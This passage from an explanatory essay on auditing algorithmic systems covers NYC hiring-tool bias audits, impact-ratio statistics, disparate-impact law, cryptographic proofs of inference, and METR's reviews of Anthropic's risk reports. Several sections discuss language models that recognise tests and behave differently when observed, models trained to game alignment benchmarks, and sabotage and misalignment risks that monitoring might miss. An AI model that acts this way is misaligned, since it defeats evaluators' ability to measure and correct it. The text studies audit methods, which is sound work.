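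A scoring tool gives each candidate a number, and the employer decides how to use it. The auditor finds the median score of all candidates, calculates what share of each group scored above it, and divides each share by the highest group's share to get an impact ratio. This can miss a large gap near the top. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 100 candidates with the highest scores, and 70 of them are men, it interviews 14% of the men and 6% of the women, a ratio of 0.43. Gerchick and colleagues call the median unrealistic for this reason and recommend that auditors measure disparities at every point in the range of scores.

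The employer must publish a summary on the jobs section of its website before it uses the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, each group's rates and ratios, and the number of people whose group is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Penalties are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

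Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. One of DCWP's own examples includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, and an employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists a missing audit, summary or notice as grounds for reporting an employer, but does not list a bad result. However, the law preserves candidates' right to sue under other laws, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may be giving them evidence.

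### Small samples and missing groups

An impact ratio from a small sample may be far from the one the system would produce over many more cases. Suppose an auditor examines only 200 of the bank's applicants from each group and finds 120 approvals in group A and 100 in group B. The ratio R is again 0.83. An approximate 95% *confidence interval* runs from R × e^(−1.96s) to R × e^(1.96s), where

s = √[ (1 − p_A) / (n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B) / (n_B p_B) ]

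Here the p's are the approval rates and the n's are the numbers of applicants. For this sample, s is √(0.4/120 + 0.5/100), or about 0.091, and the interval runs from 0.70 to 1.00. If auditors drew many such samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true ratio. The sample is therefore compatible with both a serious disparity and almost none.

For the full year's 10,000 applications, s falls to about 0.019 and the interval narrows to between 0.803 and 0.865. The ratio for that year comes from an exact count, so the interval matters only for what the network would do with similar applicants in future. The interval is well below 1, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap, but it only just excludes 0.8. Even with 10,000 applicants, the bank can barely show that its network satisfies the four-fifths rule, and most employers have far fewer candidates.

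DCWP does not require auditors to report confidence intervals. It lets employers use artificial test data when they have too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but its definitions do not specify how much is enough.

Missing information about groups causes a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose another 1,000 people apply to the bank without revealing their group, and it approves 400 of them and refuses 600. In the worst case, all 400 belong to group A and all 600 to group B. The bank has then approved 4,000 of 6,400 applicants from group A, or 62.5%, and 2,000 of 4,600 from group B, or 43.5%, so the ratio is 0.70. If instead the 400 belong to group B and the 600 to group A, the bank has approved 54.5% of each group and the ratio is 1.

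Missing data on one applicant in eleven can therefore leave as much doubt as a sample of only 400 people. A larger sample would reduce sampling error, but this doubt would remain if the same share of applicants did not disclose their group. The extreme cases are unlikely, but even if the 1,000 people were 60% group A and 40% group B, like the other applicants, the worst case would be 0.75, which is still below four-fifths.

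Local Law 144's auditors must report how many people are missing from the calculation, but not how many of those the tool selected. A reader who knows only the total has to allow for every possibility. Gerchick and colleagues do this by assigning all x missing people to one group and leaving the others unchanged. If the tool selected S of that group's N known members, its true selection rate lies between

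S / (N + x) and (S + x) / (N + x)

For the bank's group B, these limits are 40% and 60%. Dividing by group A's 60% gives a ratio between 0.67 and 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of people whose group is unknown, which would allow tighter limits.

### Rare failures

A few hundred cases can give a rough idea of an approval rate, but showing that a failure is rare takes many more cases. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the bank's software passes the wrong figures to the network. She compares 300 applicants' forms with the logs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to about 5% when p is 1%, so she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The software could still pass on the wrong figures for up to 100 of the bank's applicants a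 year.

Statisticians call the general version of this the *rule of three*. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, or one applicant a year, the auditor would need about 30,000 trials without an error, which is three years of the bank's applications. If she found one error, she would need about 47,000 trials in total.

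The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Running the same application 30,000 times would give her no more information than running it once. She could generate artificial applications to reach 30,000, but the limit would then apply to that artificial mix, and only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers published under Local Law 144 from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. These included audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of them use applicant tracking software, which often processes candidates automatically.

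At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. None of these low ratios came from a comparison of men and women alone. A smaller, earlier collection of 13 reports contained 386 ratios, and 96% of them were above 0.8. The two results can be reconciled because an audit can include 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Ratios in the same audit are not independent, but the calculation suggests that one low ratio among many is weak evidence against a tool.

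Missing data make the high ratios less reassuring too. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for far more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

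Some audits had little connection with the tool's real effects. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and one auditor had produced the test scores with a random number generator. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. DCWP also allows auditors to pool real data from several employers, which produces larger samples, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Ratios above 1, which are impossible under DCWP's definition, appeared in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors had used a different comparison group from the one the definition requires.

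One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect.

### Null compliance

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure how many employers obeyed the law. In the law's first months, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

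These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight their recruiters give the score. Outsiders can't see that weight, so they can't tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or doesn't use such a tool at all. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation.

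Employers may also have a financial reason not to publish. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and points out that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a poor ratio might prefer to risk the penalty. If enough employers do this, the published audits will mostly cover tools with good results, so nobody can use them to estimate how hiring software performs across the city.

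### Enforcement in New York City

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received few. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that her department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this law when it passed, and took an "education-first approach". The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied, because to complain, a rejected candidate would have to know that an employer had used a tool, that the law covered it, and that an audit was missing.

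In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

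Those 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. It may never become clear how many were real. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to investigate all 17 fully or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits under the law and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

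DCWP has since become much more aggressive in other areas. Sam Levine, a former senior Federal Trade Commission official, took over as commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published in April, describes a new rule against hidden hotel fees and cases against delivery platforms and employment agencies, including one judgment with more than $2.2 million in penalties. None of the cases it lists was brought under Local Law 144.

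DCWP could now do more about hiring software if it chose to. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws.

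### What approval rates reveal and conceal

Counting outputs measures the combined effect of everything the network does, even if it uses postcode as a proxy for group membership without the developers noticing. The method works equally well for a language model or a human loan officer.

The ratio does not explain the gap, however. Suppose the network approves 70% of applicants with low debts and 30% of those with high debts in both groups. If 75% of group A and 50% of group B have low debts, it will approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B. The difference in debts would then account for the whole gap. Whether it justifies the gap depends on how well debt predicts repayment, which approval rates do not measure.

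They also don't show why the bank refused a particular person. The applicant with eight months in her job is among the 2,000 people refused from group B or the 2,400 from group A, and neither figure shows whether her postcode affected the decision.

Equal approval rates can hide the use of a forbidden factor. A network might refuse 200 reliable applicants from group B because of the district they live in, and approve 200 unreliable ones from group B in another district. The bank's totals would not change. An auditor could discover this by rerunning the network on individual files with different postcodes, but not by counting approvals.

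An auditor could count defaults as well as approvals, but the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused. Suppose 5% of approved borrowers in each group default, so that the network seems equally accurate for both. In group B, 1,900 borrowers repaid and 2,000 applicants were refused. The share of creditworthy applicants in group B that the network refused could be anywhere from zero, if none of those 2,000 would have repaid, to 51% (2,000 of 3,900), if all of them would have.

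The bank could narrow this range by lending to a random sample of the people its network refuses. If it lent to 100 refused applicants from group B and 60 repaid, it could estimate that the network had wrongly refused about 1,200 of the 2,000, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,000 to 1,400. But it would have to accept 40 defaults. Hiring software has the same problem, because an employer never learns how well a rejected candidate would have done the job.

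### The federal retreat from disparate-impact law

An impact ratio is most useful in court for claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disadvantage a group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the company had required a school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that didn't need them. In 1991, Congress wrote these claims into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination.

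Under Title VII, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can respond that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that causes less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt. Output audits are the natural evidence of a disparity, and they can also help identify alternatives. If removing postcode from the bank's network raised the ratio from 0.83 to 0.92 and the network still predicted defaults equally well, a claimant under a similar rule for lending would have a strong argument. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee a defence, because courts also consider whether a gap is statistically significant, and the bank's clearly is.

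The federal government began to abandon such cases in 2025. In April, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority and to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. He argued in the order that such liability practically forces businesses to consider race and balance their numbers to avoid lawsuits. This is a reasonable worry about a fixed threshold such as four-fifths, which an employer could meet by adjusting its selections. But without disparate-impact claims, a claimant generally has to prove intentional discrimination, which is hard when an optimiser set the weights and no one at the bank decided how postcode should count.

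In July 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone. Neither step changed Title VII, so workers can still bring their own cases. In May 2025, for example, a federal court in California let applicants aged 40 and over proceed with a nationwide collective action alleging that Workday's software screened them out.

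Disparate-impact claims about lending have a weaker legal basis, because ECOA's text does not mention them. They relied largely on an "effects test" in Regulation B and its commentary. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed to remove the test and to state that ECOA does not authorise such claims. Under such a rule, the bank would not have to justify a ratio of 0.83 to federal regulators. The ratio could still support a claim that the bank deliberately used postcode as a substitute for group membership, but the claimant would need other evidence of intent.

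States can still use this evidence under their own laws. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest, partly over a model that used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state's attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. New York City's human rights law expressly allows disparate-impact claims, so a low ratio that an employer publishes under Local Law 144 can still be used as evidence against the employer. DCWP wrote the formula for the ratio into its own rule, so the audits would continue even if federal agencies withdrew the 1978 guidelines.

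## Outside auditors, their access and the system they test

New York City requires an independent auditor for some hiring software, but the auditor only has to count outputs. An outsider can also audit how a firm governs its system, as the auditors at AstraZeneca did when they interviewed managers and read sample documents. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* borrows a distinction from earlier research between *technology-oriented audits*, which examine a system's properties and capabilities, and *process audits*, which examine the provider's governance and quality management. It notes that researchers who study one kind have little dialogue with those who study the other.

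At the bank, a technology-oriented audit might check whether the default rate among approved applicants is below the bank's limit of 8%. A process audit would check who can replace the network and whether anybody tests the new version first. The network could do well this year only because one careful engineer happens to check every version, and a process audit should reveal that the bank depends on her. But a bank could pass a process audit even if its network rejects reliable applicants.

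A firm's own auditors usually have the best access. However, Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because firms conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results. If external audits take place only after launch, people may suffer harm before anyone fixes the problem.

### Accounts, controls and levels of assurance

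Financial auditors have long checked both outcomes and processes. When they audit a company's accounts, they check whether the figures are right, for instance by asking a sample of customers to confirm what they owe. When they audit its *internal controls*, they check the procedures meant to keep the figures right, such as a rule that nobody may both approve and make a payment. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls.

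An auditor of controls checks whether a procedure would work if people followed it, and then whether they do. Suppose the bank's rules require a second team to approve each new version of the network before it goes live. The auditor lists the versions that went live and looks for the approval of each one. If version 5 went live on 2 June and the approval is dated 9 June, the control failed, even if version 5 is excellent. Accountants call a serious failing of this kind a *material weakness*, and a company can have one even when its accounts are correct.

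Evidence about controls also affects how many individual decisions an auditor needs to check. Auditing textbooks express this as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a serious error exists and the auditor fails to report it. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the firm had no controls, control risk is the chance that the controls would miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it too.

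Suppose an auditor is worried that at least 2% of the bank's decisions used the wrong figures. She puts the inherent risk at 50% and the control risk at 40%, and wants an audit risk of 5%. Her tests may then have a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%. Checking 69 randomly chosen files achieves this, because 0.98⁶⁹ is about 0.25. If she finds the controls are useless, the detection risk must fall to 10% and she needs 114 files. The percentages are her own judgements, so the formula mainly helps her reason consistently.

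*Assurance* is how confident an auditor says she is in a conclusion. With *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute, she gives a positive opinion, for example that the bank's reported default rate is accurate in all material respects. With *limited assurance*, she does less work and states only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest the rate is wrong. The second statement is much weaker, but a careless reader of the bank's website could easily miss the difference.

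People who evaluate AI do not always use "assurance" this way. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* uses it for a constructive review of both process and outcomes throughout a system's life, and reserves "audit" for a check of outcomes, mostly after launch. The paper describes a method, meant to help improve systems, that includes interviews and a scoring grid. Trials on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing assistance tool at a public agency found problems specific to each system. A firm that advertises "third-party assurance" might mean either this sort of advice or an accountant's formal opinion.

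### Yearly audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks of its recommendation algorithms. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give access to relevant data and premises. The European Commission's auditing rules call for reasonable assurance, which means a high but not absolute level of confidence in the auditor's conclusions.

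The auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to report how it will make them or why it won't.

The first reports appeared in late 2024, many of them from large accounting and consulting firms. Auditors reached positive conclusions on many duties and negative ones on others. Under the Commission's rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a minor gap in its advertising records can therefore receive the same overall opinion as one that has ignored serious risks to children, so readers need to look at the conclusion on each duty.

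Some of these duties are much easier to audit than others. An auditor can establish whether a platform publishes a searchable list of its advertisements. It is much harder for her to assess whether the platform has done enough about risks to public debate, because the Act sets no numerical standard. The platform tells her which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and unless she has better ones, she may certify that it met a target it chose.

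### What an auditor can see

An auditor with *black-box access* can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, she can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Neither term covers access to logs, documents or staff, which often matters more. The table shows which claims each kind of access can support at the bank.

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
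|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | How the network responds to applications she invents, including copies with one input changed | How often such applications occur in practice, and any rare response she did not trigger |
| Logs of live decisions | Approval rates, and whether the bank applied the right cut-off | Why the network gave those scores |
| Weights and software | Which version the bank has, and whether the code contains special rules | Whether the training data were suitable |
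| Training data, test data and test reports | Whether the data cover the kinds of people who apply, and whether the test used loans from the training data | What staff did but did not record |
| Interviews and internal messages | What staff knew, and whether they follow the procedures | Whether their accounts are accurate |

Black-box tests are poor at finding rare or hidden behaviour. Suppose an engineer has made the bank's software approve anyone whose income is exactly €31,417. An auditor who sends 10,000 applications with random whole-euro incomes up to €100,000 has less than a 10% chance of using that figure even once. An auditor who can read the code could find the rule in minutes. The EU AI Act lets notified bodies examine a trained model only after they have exhausted other reasonable means, and the weakness of black-box tests is one reason to doubt that restriction.

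White-box access has limits too. The weights do not show how many people the bank refused and, as the research on internal measurements found, may not show why it refused any of them. Access is also less useful when records are poor or were never written. Verma and colleagues report that developers often treat documentation of their data as optional and unnecessary because they are working on several projects at once.

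Interviews can fill some of these gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It also questioned employees in writing and in person. Its questions once helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods could make its models' reasoning text harder to monitor. Querying the model would not have revealed that some staff had misunderstood how their colleagues trained it.

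### When a good test result does not carry over

An honest and competent test may still be a poor guide to how a system treats people, often because the firm uses a different system from the one it tested. The bank's signed report from March describes version 4 of the network, so it would not apply to version 5 if the bank retrained the network in May. Even with the same weights, raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 would lead to more refusals. For a language model, the supplier may change the model, or the agency may change the instructions it sends with each file.

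The choice of test data can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose 4% of the salaried borrowers whom the network approves default, compared with 20% of the self-employed. If 95% of the approved borrowers in the test data are salaried, the overall default rate is 4.8%, which is below the bank's limit. If only 70% of the borrowers the network approves in practice are salaried, the rate is 8.8% and the bank exceeds its limit. The bank might have chosen those test data to look good, or it might have had better records for salaried borrowers. In either case, the auditor should compare the test data with live applications.

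A system may also behave differently during a test than in normal use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests. The software used signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emissions controls in full during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

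The laboratory measured the emissions correctly, but only under conditions that the software could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The bank could cheat similarly by having its software send applications from the auditor's computer to a more generous version of its network, leaving the original unaltered.

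Language models can recognise tests without being designed to, because test questions often look artificial and their training data includes a lot of text about how people test AI. Anthropic's internal measurements showed signs that a model had detected a possible test far more often during tests than in ordinary use. Auditors have to allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects a possible test, although detection alone doesn't show that it does.

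Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 of an auditor's tests. By the rule of three, she could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of cases. But if the model recognised 900 of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the other 100 are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises to about 3%. She generally can't tell how many tests the model recognised, so she doesn't know which limit applies.

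Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those benchmarks.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can help with the risk that a firm tests one version and uses another. Before the test, the bank can publish a *commitment*, a value that fixes its choice of weights without revealing them. In the simplest kind, it calculates

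c = H(W, r)

where W is the list of weights, r is a long random number and H calculates a hash of the two. The bank cannot in practice find other weights that give the same c, and the random number stops outsiders from checking guesses about the weights. If the bank later shows W and r to an auditor, she can recalculate c and confirm that she has the right version. She can then rerun any decision from the log.

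That is probably enough for the bank, since it can show five inputs' worth of weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. But a company that has spent heavily on a language model may refuse to let an outsider have its weights. It could then use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The statement here is that the company knows some W and r for which

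H(W, r) = c and f(W, x) = y

where x is the input, y is the output and f is the calculation that the model performs.

Systems of this kind generally rewrite the calculation as equations between polynomials. The company commits to its polynomials, and the checker then tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the degree is a million and there are 2⁶¹ possible points, a false equation has less than a one-in-two-trillion chance of passing. More random numbers hide the weights.

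Until recently, such proofs seemed impractical for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. It is meant for people who use a model over the internet and cannot tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has tampered with the reply.

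The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end graphics chip can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

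A chatbot company could hardly afford to prove every reply, but the public lending agency could afford to prove all of its own. At 1,024 tokens per application, one chip could prove 10,000 applications in about 26 hours. The proofs would fill about 188 gigabytes and take around 47 hours to check. A larger service could commit to all its replies and prove only a random 1% of them. Since each proven reply would cost 72 to 94 times as much as an ordinary one, this would add roughly 70% to 95% to the service's computing costs.

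The team formally proved that its protocol is sound but does not promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code match, so someone has to check by hand. More importantly, a valid proof from the protocol shows only that the committed model produced a particular output from a particular input, not that the input was true, that the model was fair, or that the agency followed the model's recommendation. The auditor must also make sure that the model she tested is the committed one, for instance by asking for proofs during the test as well.

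### Sampling live decisions

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by checking decisions after the system has made them. She picks log entries at random, reruns the committed version on the recorded inputs, and compares the results with the letters that the bank sent. The system cannot treat her sample differently, because she chooses it after the system has decided. If the bank secretly used another version that changed 2% of its decisions, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one changed decision.

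The bank could still leave awkward cases out of the log, so the auditor should draw her sample from records that the bank has other reasons to keep accurate, such as its loan accounts and its register of incoming applications. She can also compare the recorded inputs with payslips and employment contracts, a check that a cryptographic proof does not provide.

Sampling works less well for rare disasters. An auditor of a lender can look at hundreds of ordinary loan refusals, but an auditor checking whether a powerful model might one day sabotage its developer may find no examples in any sample of practical size. She has to rely on indirect evidence about what the model can do, how it behaves in tests, and whether safeguards would stop it.

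### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) made this kind of indirect argument. One section argued that catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, roughly a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely. Its reasons included that the models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. It also argued that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, given Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its training methods and its tests. One limitation Anthropic listed was that its models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

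Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because of some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

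Good safeguards might keep the risk low for the next model, but if the risk was low because the models could not do much harm, the conclusion could stop being true as soon as Anthropic trained a more capable one. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This falls well short of what accountants call reasonable assurance. Even limited assurance, which states that nothing had come to the reviewers' attention to suggest a problem, would mean little if the evidence might not have revealed one.

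METR's reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after Anthropic's comments. The veto is still a problem because if a company blocks a critical review, the public may never learn that it existed. The published reviews could then be more favorable than the full set of reviews written.

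METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

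Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not exactly false, but an outsider without access to the private report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

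Reviews can also change the document under review. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

All of these reviews start from a report that the developer wrote. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside the companies over a fixed period of about a month. METR (2026) argues for such periodic, company-wide assessments over tests of a single model at release. This seems right for internal risks, since employees may use a model for months before the public does, and some models are never released.

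### New demand for auditors

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires independent audits of the largest AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on these developers, and that its audit requirement goes further than the other two states' laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the yearly audits start a year later.

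The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, applies the audit duty to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Act concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The bank's network is far too small to be covered.

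Each developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section that contains these duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. This is mainly a process audit, similar in spirit to a section 404 audit. The auditor does not have to test the models or decide whether they are safe.

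The engrossed bill gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are reasonable for the weights of a dangerous model. They would be a serious obstacle if the developer applied them to ordinary test results, because an auditor needs notes to compare documents and to defend her conclusions later.

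Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as security allows. Latham & Watkins (2026) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is less than one day's revenue.

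California has considered a voluntary scheme. SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or damage. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* proposed a similar system of licensed private regulators. The legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose whichever organisation grants one most easily. As of July 2026, Latham & Watkins found no equivalent of Illinois's mandatory audit in California or New York law.

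The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what the auditors should check.

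### Who sets the standard and who pays

An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules that the company did not write. Illinois requires auditors of AI developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but no comparable rules exist for AI risk. Cotra thinks much of the talk of verifying and auditing is premature for this reason. Companies do not make standard safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

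This objection is strongest against audits that conclude a model is safe, and weaker against audits of whether a developer ran the tests it promised, kept the weights secure or reported an incident on time. Auditors can do these checks now, and the checks can produce the records needed for better standards. But when a developer writes its own framework, as in Illinois, it can pass an audit by promising very little.

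A more familiar problem is that firms generally choose and pay their auditors, who hope to be hired again. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted the non-audit work auditors could do for their audit clients and set up a public board to inspect auditors. The engrossed Illinois bill forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and bans payment that depends on the audit's result. It does not stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

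Auditors can also be too close to a firm without taking its money. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that METR has too few staff and too many personal connections with the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Comparable ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

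METR's reviews since then suggest that Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR as a check. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and disputed how the company had presented its own figures. The comparison with bank supervisors is still poor, because a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave. If Anthropic ended METR's access after a damaging review, METR could complain publicly but could not restore its access.

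There is good evidence that who chooses and pays the auditor affects the audit's accuracy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired their own pollution auditors. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their emissions.

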